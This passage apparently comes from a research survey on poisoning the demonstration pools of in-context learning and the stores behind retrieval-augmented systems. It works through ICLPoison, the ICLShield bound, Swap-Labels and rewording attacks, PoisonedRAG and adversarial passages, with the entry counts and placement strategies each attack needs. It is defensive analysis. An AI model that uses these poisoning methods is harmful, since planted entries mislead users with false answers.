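Results for ICLPoison, which changes a few words in each example to disturb the model's hidden states, allow a rough test of how damage depends on the number of poisoned demonstrations in a prompt. When the attack replaced words with synonyms throughout the pool, Llama2-7B lost 70.1 points of accuracy on SST2. If one poisoned demonstration were enough to cause the full loss, the average loss at lower poisoning rates would be 70.1 points times the share of prompts with at least one. If the loss grew in proportion to the poisoned share of the prompt, the average would be 70.1 points times $p$. The table compares both predictions with the losses that He and colleagues measured, in percentage points.

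| Poison rate | Prompts with at least one | Predicted loss if one does full damage | Predicted loss if proportional to share | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 28.7 | 7.0 | 13.0 |
| 20% | 67% | 47.1 | 14.0 | 21.5 |
| 50% | 97% | 67.9 | 35.1 | 42.3 |

All three measured losses are higher than the proportional prediction, but only by 22% to 28% of the gap between it and the full-damage prediction. The same calculation gives 19% to 26% for character changes and 28% to 41% for added tokens. The smaller losses in the preprint by He and colleagues match the proportional prediction almost exactly at the 10% and 20% rates.

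The published synonym figures fit a simple rule in which the first poisoned demonstration in a prompt lowers accuracy by about 27 points and each further one lowers it by just under 11. This rule predicts losses of 12.0, 21.6 and 42.6 points at the three rates, each within about a point of the published figure. Other rules would fit too, because there are only three measurements and four unknown values (the losses from one, two, three and four poisoned demonstrations). He and colleagues did not make this comparison, which uses their averages for one model and one dataset. A better test would fix the number of poisoned demonstrations in every prompt and measure accuracy at each number from zero to five.

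If the rule is roughly right, a few poisoned entries achieve very little under random selection. Ten in a pool of 10,000 would reach about 0.5% of prompts and lower average accuracy by about 0.13 points, which is too small a loss for an operator to notice.

He and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations and concluded that more examples make manipulation easier and the effect stronger, but their figures don't clearly support this. On Emo, the accuracy loss from synonyms rose from 46.5 points with three demonstrations to 67.5 with seven because clean accuracy rose from 58.0% to 79.2%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed (11.5% and 11.7%). On SST2, the loss was 70.2 points with three demonstrations and 73.4 with seven. Every entry in these pools was poisoned, so every prompt was fully poisoned whatever its length, and the experiment can't separate the two hypotheses.

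*Learning to grok* (2024) offers some support for the proportional view in a much simpler setting, where small transformers learned modular arithmetic from examples in their input. Corrupting the label of one example did not affect a four-layer model on long sequences, and the model withstood corruption of about 40% of the labels. The paper takes the first result as a hint that the model uses a weighted average of its examples, in which one bad example among many would count for little. However, corrupted labels easily overwhelmed a two-layer model, so this resistance is not a general property of in-context learning. The results also may not carry over to a language model classifying reviews from five examples, which is very different from either network.

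### Placing entries beside a query

When a system retrieves nearest neighbours, the attacker can choose which queries to affect. For example, a system might draw five demonstrations per prompt from a pool of 10,000 entries, including the poisoned ones. To change the answer to one query, the attacker could place five entries closer to it than any clean entry. The retriever would then return all five, filling the prompt with poisoned demonstrations even though the poison rate is only 0.05%.

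If entries were selected at random, at least one of the same five would appear in only about 0.25% of prompts, nearly always without the others. All five would appear together in about one in $8 \times 10^{17}$ prompts. The attacker also couldn't target a particular query, because every query would have the same small chance of receiving a poisoned entry.

An attack on many kinds of query needs more entries. Suppose the queries fall into 200 separate regions of the embedding space, and the attacker wants to fill three of the five demonstration places for queries in every region. That takes 600 entries, a poison rate of 6%. On average, 60% of the demonstrations in a prompt are then poisoned. With random selection from the same pool, the average would be 6%, and only about 0.2% of prompts would contain three or more poisoned demonstrations. The attacker would need 6,000 entries to reach a 60%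 average under random selection.

Placing the entries well therefore saves a factor of ten here. In general, if the attacker takes $m$ of the $k$ places in each of $R$ regions, the attack needs $Rm$ entries and gives a poisoned share of $m/k$. Random selection would give a share of $Rm/N$, where $N$ is the size of the pool. The advantage of placement is the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{m/k}{Rm/N} = \frac{N}{Rk}$$

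For one target query in this pool, the ratio is 2,000. For 200 regions it is 10, and for 2,000 regions it is 1, where careful placement is no better than random selection. Retrieval therefore helps an attacker who targets a small part of the range of queries, and it helps less as that part grows.

The calculation makes two assumptions that favour the attacker. The first is that queries divide neatly into regions, meaning groups of queries for which the same three planted entries rank among the top five. Film reviews don't divide this neatly, and a query near the edge of a region may have five clean entries closer to it than the planted ones, so a real attack might need more entries per topic than the example suggests. The second is that the attacker knows roughly what users will ask and can write entries that rank highly for those queries, which a later section covers.

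### Poison scattered through the pool

An attacker who picks entries at random gains nothing on average from nearest-neighbour retrieval. Suppose the attacker changes only the labels and the system ranks entries by their inputs. The retriever then returns the same five entries for a given query as it did before the attack. Each has a chance $p$ of being poisoned, so the expected poisoned share of the prompt is $p$, the same as when examples are retrieved at random. The chance that at least one of the five is poisoned is again $1-(1-p)^5$.

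If the system draws five new entries at random each time, a user who repeats a query may get a poisoned prompt on one attempt and a clean one on the next. Nearest-neighbour retrieval returns the same entries for the same query unless the pool changes. At a 10% poisoning rate, about 41% of queries would always get at least one poisoned demonstration, and the rest never would. Users couldn't fix the problem by repeating an affected query, but a developer could reproduce the errors more easily.

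Some entries are also retrieved far more often than the average. If 2,000 test queries each retrieve five entries from a pool of 10,000, there are 10,000 retrievals, or an average of one per entry. Some entries may never be retrieved, while an entry close to many queries might be retrieved 40 times. An attacker who picks an entry at random is as likely to pick this one as any other, including those that are never retrieved. If the attacker can tell which entries are popular, they can alter this one and affect 40 prompts.

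This argument assumes that poisoning an entry doesn't move its embedding. Replacing several words in an example may move the embedding closer to some queries and further from others, or away from most of them. Scattered poison could then be more or less effective than the poison rate suggests, and only an experiment can show which.

### How clean and poisoned demonstrations compete

Filling three of five places helps an attacker only if three poisoned demonstrations can outweigh two clean ones. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) proposed a theory of this competition for backdoor attacks in *ICLShield*. They suppose that the model infers two concepts from a poisoned prompt: the real task, $\theta_1$, and the attacker's rule, $\theta_2$. The prompt affects how probable each concept is, and the model's answer mixes the two according to those probabilities.

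If $S$ is the set of demonstrations, let

$$C = \frac{P(\theta_1 \mid S)}{P(\theta_2 \mid S)}$$

Ren and colleagues call this the concept preference ratio. A ratio of 4 means that the demonstrations make the real task four times as probable as the attacker's rule. Their bound on the probability of a successful attack is

$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) \le \frac{1}{C+1}$$

which is 20% for a ratio of 4 and 50% for a ratio of 1. With $m$ poisoned and $n$ clean demonstrations, Bayes' theorem gives

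$$C = \frac{P(\theta_1)}{P(\theta_2)} \cdot a^m \cdot b^n$$

The first factor is the model's preference for the real task before it has read any demonstrations. The number $a$ is the probability of a poisoned demonstration's output under the real task, divided by its probability under the attacker's rule. The number $b$ is the same ratio for a clean demonstration. Poisoned demonstrations favour the attacker when $a$ is below 1, and clean ones favour the real task when $b$ is above 1. (Ren and colleagues write the equation as a proportionality, but the constant cancels when one probability is divided by the other.)

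As an illustration, suppose that the model starts with an 8 to 1 preference for the real task, that each poisoned demonstration divides the ratio by 4, and that each clean one doubles it. With five demonstrations in total, the bound is:

| Poisoned demonstrations | Clean demonstrations | Ratio $C$ | Bound on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 256 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4 | 32 | 3% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 20% |
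| 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 99% |

One poisoned demonstration does little here, and most of the change comes between the second and the fourth. In ICLPoison, by contrast, the first one apparently did the most harm. The two results are compatible because ICLPoison disrupts the task in general rather than teaching the model a rule.

These made-up numbers also show how much placement can matter. If the attacker scattered 600 entries through the pool of 10,000, the bound would average less than 2% across prompts. If the same 600 entries took three places in every prompt, and the formula still applied, the bound would be 67%.

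In this theory, the total number of demonstrations matters as well as the share that are poisoned. With two poisoned and two clean demonstrations, the ratio in the example is 2 and the bound is 33%. With six of each, the share is still half, but the ratio falls to 0.125 and the bound rises to 89%. The longer prompt helps the attacker here because each poisoned demonstration is stronger evidence than each clean one, but it would help the defender if the clean ones were stronger.

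Adding clean demonstrations can make an attack less successful. Ren and colleagues used ICLAttack on GPT-NEO-1.3B, a small open model, and on SST2 the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 92.19% of triggered inputs from the other class. This fell to 35.97% when they added clean examples, half chosen for similarity to the poisoned demonstrations and half because the model was confident of the correct answer. Randomly chosen clean examples reduced it less, so the choice of examples matters as well as their number. With the same method, the attack still succeeded 76.35% of the time on the much larger OPT-66B, which suggests that no fixed number of clean examples is enough for every model.

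### Where the bound is weak

The idea that clean and poisoned demonstrations compete is more convincing than the exact bound, which depends on several strong assumptions. One is that the model infers exactly two concepts. To support this assumption, Ren and colleagues gave OPT-1.3B either poisoned demonstrations or instructions describing the task and the attacker's rule, and found similar output distributions. This shows that demonstrations and instructions can have similar effects, but not that the model represents two separate concepts.

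They also assume that each concept gives its intended answer with certainty. Taken literally, this makes the formula useless for counting entries. If a poisoned demonstration has a wrong label, that label has zero probability under the real task, so $a$ is 0 and one such demonstration outweighs any number of clean ones. If its label is correct, as in ICLAttack, both concepts predict it with certainty, so $a$ is 1 and the demonstration has no effect. The formula makes sense only if the probabilities are close to 0 or 1 without reaching them. A wrongly labelled demonstration then changes the ratio a lot, while a correctly labelled one changes it only a little, so an attacker using correct labels needs several.

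Another assumption is that the probabilities of the two concepts vary independently from one query to the next. They can't if there are only two concepts, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The inequality for the average ratio holds without this assumption, but it is only about an average, so the formula describes average success better than it limits success on any particular query. For example, if an attack succeeds with probability 10% on one query and 90% on another, the two concepts are equally probable on average. This gives a ratio of 1 and a bound of 50%, which the attack exceeds on the second query.

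Finally, the proof requires test queries to be independent of the demonstrations. This is reasonable when the system draws demonstrations at random or uses a fixed set, but a similarity retriever selects them based on the query. The derivation also treats each demonstration as separate evidence, although five near-copies of one poisoned entry may influence the model less than five different ones. A developer therefore can't use the bound to determine how many poisoned entries a nearest-neighbour system can tolerate.

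### The same count in different systems

The table below gives the number of poisoned entries an attacker would need in a pool of 10,000, again with five demonstrations per prompt. It covers only how many of the demonstrations in the prompt are poisoned, not whether the model would follow them.

| Attacker's aim | Selection rule | Poisoned entries | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five places for one query | Nearest neighbour | 5 | 0.05% |
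| Three places in each of 200 query regions | Nearest neighbour | 600 | 6% |
| At least one place in half of all prompts | Random | About 1,300 | 13% |
| At least three places in half of all prompts | Random | 5,000 | 50% |
| Three places in each of 2,000 query regions | Nearest neighbour | 6,000 | 60% |

Taking three places in each of 200 regions would require 600 entries whatever the value of $k$, but three places are a smaller share of a longer prompt. Five entries beside a query fill a five-example prompt but only a tenth of a 50-example prompt, so retrieving more neighbours weakens a narrow attack. Under random selection, a longer prompt is more likely to include a poisoned entry. With 50 demonstrations, a poison rate of about 1.4% would be enough to put at least one poisoned entry in half of all prompts, but one demonstration in 50 may have little influence.

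When examples are selected at random, the number of poisoned entries an attacker needs grows in proportion to the pool. If the pool grew from 10,000 entries to a million, the attacker would need 100 times as many to keep the same poison rate. A narrow attack on a retrieval system needs a roughly fixed number, because five poisoned entries close to one query could still fill its prompt, provided that none of the new clean entries were closer.

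Studies of poisoned training data also distinguish the number of poisoned examples from their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number an attack needs stays nearly constant, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data depended on the size of the training set as well as the poisoned fraction. Those counts don't carry over to demonstration pools, because training can use every poisoned example, whereas a prompt contains only the few examples that the system selects. A claim that "five entries are enough" therefore means little without the selection rule, the range of queries the attacker wants to affect, and the number of demonstrations in each prompt.

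## Does retrieval by similarity make poisoning worse?

Retrieval by similarity can make poisoning worse in two ways. It may select poisoned entries more often than random selection would, and the model may rely more on demonstrations that resemble the query. The arithmetic in the previous section shows that the effect on selection can be very large when an attacker places entries close to a few queries. The effect on reliance seems smaller. In the main experiment on it, Yu and colleagues found that retrieval made reworded demonstrations somewhat more harmful but had no consistent effect on attacks that changed labels.

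The two effects multiply:

$$\frac{P_{\text{ret}}(\text{success})}{P_{\text{rand}}(\text{success})} = \frac{P_{\text{ret}}(\text{selected})}{P_{\text{rand}}(\text{selected})} \times \frac{P_{\text{ret}}(\text{effect} \mid \text{selected})}{P_{\text{rand}}(\text{effect} \mid \text{selected})}$$

Suppose a poisoned entry reaches 4% of prompts under random selection and works in 25% of those, so the attack succeeds 1% of the time. If retrieval raises these figures to 60% and 30%, the attack succeeds 18% of the time. In this made-up case, selection accounts for a factor of 15 and reliance for a factor of 1.2. An experiment that alters demonstrations after selection puts poisoned entries in every prompt under both methods, so it measures only reliance.

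### Three attacks on selected demonstrations

Yu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B with eight demonstrations per prompt. Three of their six datasets, SST-2, MR and CR, contain film or product reviews labelled positive or negative. In RTE and MNLI, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another, and in TREC it is to identify the type of answer a question calls for, such as a person, a place or a number. They either drew the demonstrations at random, averaging results over three seeds, or selected them with BM25 or one of two embedding retrievers, SBERT and Instructor. Attack success again means the share of clean accuracy lost.

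*Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that changes the wording of the demonstrations but not their labels. Like DICE, it uses a greedy search that starts with the most influential part of the text and stops once the model answers a particular query incorrectly. At each word, the search tries inserting, deleting and swapping characters or replacing the whole word, and keeps the change that most reduces the probability of the correct answer. Yu and colleagues capped the changes at 15%, and on RTE and MNLI they altered only the second of the two statements, which is usually much shorter.

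The Swap-Labels attack changes the examples' labels but not their text. It first replaces each label in turn with a meaningless word and measures how much the model's probabilities for the possible answers change. It then changes the most influential label to a different one, keeps the change if the correct answer becomes less likely, and moves on to the next label. Swap-Labels (Fix) works the same way, except that each label must appear in the prompt as often as before. If five of the eight reviews were labeled positive and three negative, the altered prompt must have the same counts.

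The table gives the attack success rate in per cent, averaged over the six datasets. The last row is the plain average of the three attacks.

| Attack | Random | BM25 | SBERT | Instructor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded text | 24.1 | 27.7 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| Swap-Labels | 88.8 | 90.6 | 91.2 | 88.9 |
| Swap-Labels (Fix) | 59.8 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 56.4 |
| Average | 57.6 | 57.1 | 59.1 | 58.9 |

The abstract claims that retrieval increases the success of demonstration attacks by 2%. In these figures, BM25 lowers the average by 0.5 points, SBERT raises it by 1.5 and Instructor raises it by 1.3, so the mean increase is 0.8 points. The 2% may be SBERT's figure rounded up. The effect also differs widely between attacks, which neither number shows.

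### Where retrieval mattered and where it did not

The evidence for greater reliance is strongest for reworded text. All three retrievers had higher attack success rates than random selection on five of the six datasets. The exception was SST-2, where the rate was 33.6% for random selection and at most 28.2% for any retriever. The number of demonstrations made little difference to the gap. Rates recalculated from the accuracies Yu and colleagues list are 17.7% for random selection and 23.6% to 25.3% for the retrievers with two demonstrations, and 26.1% for random selection and 32.2% to 33.7% for the retrievers with sixteen.

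A larger relative loss doesn't necessarily leave retrieval less accurate than random selection, because retrieval starts from higher accuracy. With eight clean demonstrations, average accuracy was 83.2% for SBERT and 79.9% for random selection. Under the rewording attack, however, SBERT fell below random selection, to 57.2% versus 60.7%. The BM25 result is less certain than the others. Its figures for the six datasets average 28.3%, not the reported 27.7%, and using the accuracy listed for SST-2 would lower the average to 26.7%.

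Swap-Labels destroys almost nine tenths of the accuracy under every selection rule, so the rules can differ little. Under the Fix version, retrieval appears to protect the model, mostly because of the results on TREC. The attack success rate on TREC was 40.6% with random selection, about 10% with BM25 and SBERT, and 3.4% with Instructor. On the other five datasets, the averages were 63.7% for random selection, 61.7% for BM25, 63.5% for SBERT and 67.0% for Instructor.

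A likely reason is that the nearest neighbours of a question often have the same label. If all eight neighbours are questions about places, an attack that rearranges their labels changes nothing. The results with two demonstrations fit this explanation. On CR, the Fix attack lowered accuracy from 93% to 63% with random selection, but only from 93% to 91% with Instructor. If this is right, the attack success rate depends on how varied the retrieved labels are and how much the model relies on them. An attacker who can write any label into the pool isn't limited in this way.

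Without TREC, the mean increase across the three attacks and three retrievers is 3.3 points instead of 0.8. There is no good reason to ignore TREC, but an average that changes this much with one dataset can't support a precise estimate. Accuracy with the random draws also varied a lot under the Fix attack, with a standard deviation across the three seeds of 15 points on MR and 16.5 on CR, far more than most of the differences between selection rules.

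The limits on the attacker matter more than any of this. With eight random demonstrations on RTE, Wang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 100% for LLaMA-7B, while Yu and colleagues reported 14.3% for its successor with the same basic method. Wang and colleagues did not use the 15% cap, but required each altered demonstration to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. The models and prompts also differed, so the cap may not explain the whole gap.

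All three attacks also use the query and its correct answer, which someone poisoning a pool rarely has in advance. Wang and colleagues therefore developed a version that searches for changes that mislead the model on several sample queries at once. It reached a success rate of 72.3% on unseen queries from DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, although the altered demonstrations were still always in the prompt.

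### Copying the label of a similar example

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) described a copying effect, in which the model's answer follows the label of a demonstration that closely resembles the query. The extreme case was tested by placing an exact copy of the query among the demonstrations. When the copy had the wrong label, GPT-J gave that label 73.9% of the time on CR, a dataset of reviews, and GPT-NeoX, a larger open model, did so 81.7% of the time. GPT-J normally misclassified only about 16% of these reviews.

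These rates may overstate copying in ordinary prompts. For this test, Lyu and colleagues used channel inference, which scores each possible label by how probable the query's text is after it. A model that has just seen the same text after "terrible" can easily predict that text after "terrible" again. In ordinary classification, the model predicts the label after the text, so an exact match might have less influence.

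Text that was similar but not identical had a less consistent effect. Lyu and colleagues took sentences from a large text collection and gave them random labels. On CR, GPT-J's accuracy was 77.8% with randomly chosen sentences and 62.1% with the sentences most similar to the query. The gap was less than three points on two-class Amazon and Yelp reviews, and on the five-class versions the similar sentences gave better results. Similar text shows the model what kind of input to expect, which can offset the harm from a wrong label.

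Using the sentences next to the closest matches and replacing the label words with synonyms raised accuracy on CR to 80.1%. The model then had neither a close match to the query nor the exact label to copy. This supports the view that copying caused much of the earlier drop in accuracy.

### Wrong outputs scattered through a pool

Attackers can rarely put an exact copy of the query in the prompt, so a more realistic way to test reliance is to scatter wrong outputs at random through the pool. As the previous section explained, these wrong outputs make up the same average share of the prompt under either selection rule. If poisoning still does more harm under retrieval, the model probably relies more on outputs whose inputs resemble the query.

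Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation*, ran this test with Llama-2-7B on six tasks that required the model to write an answer, such as a fact, a database query or a shell command. They took some wrong outputs from an unrelated task and used ChatGPT to generate others that were plausible but false. The table gives the average score over the six tasks and the share of the clean score lost.

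| Wrong outputs in the pool | Random: score | Random: loss | Nearest neighbour: score | Nearest neighbour: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | | 42.6 | |
| 20%, unrelated | 30.6 | 15% | 33.8 | 21% |
| 60%, unrelated | 14.4 | 60% | 15.4 | 64% |
| 20%, plausible | 33.7 | 6% | 39.5 | 7% |
| 60%, plausible | 27.3 | 24% | 30.1 | 29% |

In every row, nearest-neighbour retrieval lost a larger share of its score than random selection but also had the higher average score. Retrieval does better on clean data because the outputs of similar examples are useful, and it loses part of that advantage when those outputs are wrong. A developer who switched to random selection to avoid this loss would have got lower scores overall, at least with errors scattered at random.

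Retrieval became the worse choice on one task, GeoQuery, though this is not visible in the averages. GeoQuery involves turning questions about geography into database queries. When 60% of the outputs were unrelated, the score for nearest-neighbour retrieval fell from 44.2 to 10.0, while the score for random selection fell from 28.0 to 14.1. The correct output for a similar geography question is often close to the answer the model needs, so relying on it helps when the pool is clean.

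Gao, Zhang and colleagues found a sharper contrast in classification. With GPT-Neo-2.7B on film reviews and news topics, wrong labels barely affected accuracy when demonstrations were selected at random, but clearly reduced it under nearest-neighbour retrieval. Random labels caused a small loss on film reviews in the study by He and colleagues, but the demonstrations there were randomly selected, so the result may understate the harm in a system that retrieves similar reviews.

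The choice of retriever also matters. *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels* (2024) compared a retriever based on BERT embeddings with EPR, a trained retriever, on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. It reports a clear drop in accuracy with the BERT retriever as the share of wrong labels rose, and attributes this to the more balanced set of demonstrations that the BERT retriever selects. A model's reliance on demonstrations may thus depend on which labels appear together in the prompt as well as on each example's similarity to the query.

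### Training can change how much a model copies

A developer can also fine-tune a model on prompts that contain demonstrations, so that it learns to use them. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) did this with four open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral families, on translation, database queries and interpreting commands. They compared training prompts that contained random examples with ones that contained the examples most similar to each input.

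Models trained on random examples gradually stopped using the context, and their accuracy hardly improved when a closely related example was present. Models trained on similar examples kept the ability to use them, but also became somewhat more likely to copy outputs blindly. To measure blind copying, Malu and colleagues shuffled the outputs in a prompt so that no input kept its own output. A model that matched the query to the most similar input would give the output now attached to that input, while a model that copied blindly would give one of the others.

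Both kinds of copying could help an attacker, because matching by similarity would make a model follow a poisoned entry that resembles the query, and blind copying would let a poisoned entry work even without that resemblance. Training on a mixture of random and similar examples reduced blind copying and preserved the use of related examples, but it would not stop a model from following a false output attached to a close match. Malu and colleagues used clean training data and treated the shuffled prompts as an artificial stress test, so their results indicate how reliance can arise but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

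### kNN-ICL

In experiments by Yu and colleagues, attacks that reworded demonstrations were most successful against a method called kNN-ICL, which lost 77.2% of its accuracy. Ordinary in-context learning with random demonstrations lost 24.1%. kNN-ICL uses similarity to adjust the model's answer, not to retrieve demonstrations that resemble the query.

Before any queries arrive, kNN-ICL puts each training example into a prompt after a few demonstrations and stores the model's probabilities for the next token, together with the example's correct label. It does the same for each new query and finds the $m$ stored sets of probabilities closest to the query's. If $n_y$ of those neighbours have the label $y$, the method chooses the label with the highest value of

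$$0.8 \, p(y \mid P) + 0.2 \, \frac{n_y}{m}$$

where $p(y \mid P)$ is the model's own probability for that label. With two labels, even a unanimous vote by the neighbours can overturn the model's preferred answer only if the model gives it a probability below 62.5%.

This makes the size of the loss surprising. On RTE, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 2.7%, far below guessing, while accuracy with ordinary random selection was still 62.6% under the same attack. The neighbours' votes alone could not reverse confident answers, so the rewording must also have greatly changed the model's own probabilities. Changing those probabilities also changes which neighbours are found, so one altered demonstration can affect both parts of the formula.

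Swapping labels reduced accuracy by about 67% for kNN-ICL and 89% for ordinary random selection, so kNN-ICL is not more fragile in general. The 77.2% figure is also poor evidence about similarity retrieval, because the attacked demonstrations in the kNN-ICL prompt were not chosen for their similarity to the query.

### Altering the pool before selection

Yu and colleagues ran one test in which the selection method could matter. They replaced half of the pool's entries with unrelated sentences from news articles, chosen partly for their length. Accuracy fell by 4.0% with random selection, 4.8% with BM25, 5.2% with Instructor and 6.4% with SBERT.

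With random selection, a prompt of eight demonstrations would contain about four of the news sentences, and they apparently did little harm. A similarity retriever should rarely select a news sentence for a film review, so its loss may come from the useful neighbours that the news sentences replaced. The losses with BM25 and SBERT were highest on RTE, at just over 15%. Many RTE passages read like news, so the news sentences may have been more likely to rank near an RTE query.

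This result gives little reassurance about a deliberate attack, because the news sentences were not designed to rank highly or to teach the model a particular wrong answer. An attacker could write entries for both purposes, as the next section explains.

A defence from the same paper gives better evidence about how retrievers choose between altered and unaltered entries. Retrieval helped somewhat when an attacker altered the query instead of the demonstrations. Averaged over the six datasets and three such attacks, the attack success rate was 59.0% with random selection and between 54.1% and 54.9% with the retrievers. Yu and colleagues tried to improve on this with DARD, which adds altered examples to the pool. When a query has misspellings or replaced words, the retriever can then find a similarly altered example with the correct label.

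Yu and colleagues built the pool by altering RTE training examples until the model misclassified them, and put the 16,206 successful alterations into it. DARD reduced the average success rate of the three query attacks from 74.1% to 63.0% with BM25, from 82.5% to 71.7% with Instructor and from 88.2% to 58.5% with SBERT. The 15% reduction claimed in the abstract comes from comparing DARD using SBERT with an undefended system using BM25. The gains may also be overstated, because the team used the test queries to choose which training examples to alter.

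DARD allows only one version of each example in a prompt. Without this rule, most of the examples retrieved for a query were variants of the same original, which lowered both accuracy and robustness. Yu and colleagues don't report how much accuracy fell without it.

An attacker could exploit the same crowding, because if one poisoned entry ranks highly for a query, close variants of it will probably rank highly too and push out clean entries. The placement arithmetic was based on the assumption that an attacker could fill several places this way, and the DARD result shows that a real retriever can return mostly variants of one example. The variants in DARD had correct labels and still did harm, presumably because eight versions of one example give the model less information than eight different examples. If the labels were false, the prompt would also lack the clean demonstrations that might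 have outweighed them.

### Results on other models

Yu and colleagues repeated the attacks on RTE with Llama-2-13B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Gemma-7B, and most still worked. Vicuna was more sensitive than the others to reworded demonstrations, and Gemma was more vulnerable when the attacker changed the text or labels of the demonstrations. Unrelated news sentences had almost no effect on Vicuna, which was further trained to follow instructions.

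They also tested whether altered prompts made for one model worked on another. Most attacks transferred to models of similar size, with success rates between 15% and 40%, but those that reworded demonstrations did not. Swapping labels was less effective against models trained to follow instructions. Average success was about 6% lower for Llama-2-70B than for the 13B version, but larger models weren't always less vulnerable. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, which sends each token through only some of its specialised components, was at least as vulnerable as the smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct.

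All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Comparisons of retrieval with random selection on newer models appear to cover only clean examples, and their results are mixed. *MHA-RAG* (2025) found that replacing the five most similar examples with random ones lowered scores, particularly for Qwen3-4B, in one case from 75.9 to 54.4. With Llama-3.2-3B, however, random examples gave slightly better results.

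*Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) tested worked solutions as demonstrations on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, choosing them either by similarity or at random. Similar problems were not reliably better than random ones, and in some settings they made performance significantly worse. The paper suggests that worked solutions to similar problems may be more distracting. If so, a poisoned solution to a similar problem might be especially harmful, even in a system where retrieval brings no benefit on clean data.

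## How can an entry be made to win selection for ordinary queries?

An attacker who can't put a trigger into the user's query has to write entries that rank highly for queries people would send anyway. The attacker can imitate one expected query, or search for a text whose embedding is close to those of many queries. The search usually requires access to the retriever. Entries made with each method have outranked millions of clean texts in document collections. Few studies have tested these methods directly on example pools, and the two main ones concern code generation.

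### Why a demonstration can be easier to place than a document

A poisoned document has to resemble the question and state the false answer. Zou and colleagues measured how well different texts met each requirement. For each target question, they planted five texts among the 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages that accompany Natural Questions (NQ), a question-answering dataset. The retriever, Contriever, returned five texts per question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer.

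| Planted text | Share of the five places taken | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question followed by the false passage | 96% | 97% |

On NQ, the attack needed both a copy of the question and a false passage to be reliable. The copy alone took every place among the retrieved passages but almost never changed the answer. The false passage alone often changed the answer, but clean passages took about half the places. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone took 99% of the places.

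If the retriever embeds only the inputs of demonstrations, an attacker can write an input that imitates a user's query and put the false answer in the output, where it doesn't affect the demonstration's rank.

Imitating a likely query may work less well in a demonstration pool than in an encyclopedia. Few encyclopedia passages look like questions, so a copied question matches a user's question more closely than most of them do. In a pool of film reviews, every clean input is a review, like the query, and one of them may be closer to the query than the attacker's guess. Imitation should therefore work best where users send predictable requests, such as routine support questions, and less well where inputs are long and varied.

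### Imitating one query

The last row of the table describes the black-box version of PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker can't inspect or query the retriever, query the model, or read the stored texts. Zou and colleagues also tested a white-box version, in which the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to adjust the first part of each planted text and bring its embedding closer to the question's. They targeted 100 questions per collection and planted five texts for each question.

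| Collection | Clean texts | Success, black-box | Success, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 2,681,468 | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 91% | 90% |

An attack counted as successful if PaLM 2's answer contained the attacker's chosen wrong answer. Without the attack, the system answered 70% of the NQ questions correctly, so at least 27 of the 97 successes on NQ were on questions it already got wrong. Results for seven other models were mostly similar, with success rates of 91% to 99% on GPT-4.

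Knowing the retriever made little difference. The white-box texts were retrieved slightly more often on NQ and MS-MARCO, but they changed the answers no more often. Each text took about 26 seconds to optimise, whereas copying the question takes almost no time. Zou and colleagues suspect that the optimisation slightly damages the text's meaning, and that the copied question helps the model connect the false passage with what the user asked.

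The black-box version requires the attacker to guess the question. To test the effect of wording, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each question after the texts were in place. Success fell from 97% to 87% on NQ, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO. The attack also did worse against an agent that wrote its own search queries, succeeding on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions in the same three datasets. Imitating the question can therefore still work after some rewording, but an attacker with only a rough idea of the query will probably succeed less often.

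Those figures also depend on the attacker planting five texts and the system retrieving five. When the system retrieved more, clean passages filled the extra slots and success declined. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when poisoned texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The original results suggest instead that success rises gradually with each additional poisoned text and becomes very high once more than three of the five are poisoned.

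In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked models health questions and gave them misleading documents directly, without a retrieval step. The documents substantially reduced agreement with the medical evidence, but here too, models could remain reliable when the prompt also contained helpful documents.

### Searching for one text that suits many queries

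Imitation needs new entries for each question. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, looked instead for single passages that a retriever would return for many unrelated questions. They started with a set of sample queries $Q$ and searched for the text $a$ with the highest average similarity to all of them:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} E_Q(q) \cdot E_P(a)$$

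Here $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the retriever's encoders for queries and passages, and the dot is the inner product. The search starts with an ordinary 50-token passage and repeatedly replaces one token. It uses gradients, which indicate how a small change would affect the similarity, to narrow the vocabulary to 100 candidates. It then measures the candidates' actual effect and keeps the best one. To make several passages, Zhong and colleagues clustered the sample queries and ran the search once per cluster.

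An attack succeeded if at least one planted passage appeared in the top 20 results for a query the attacker had not seen. The table gives the success rate (%) on NQ by the number of passages planted among the 2.7 million clean ones.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
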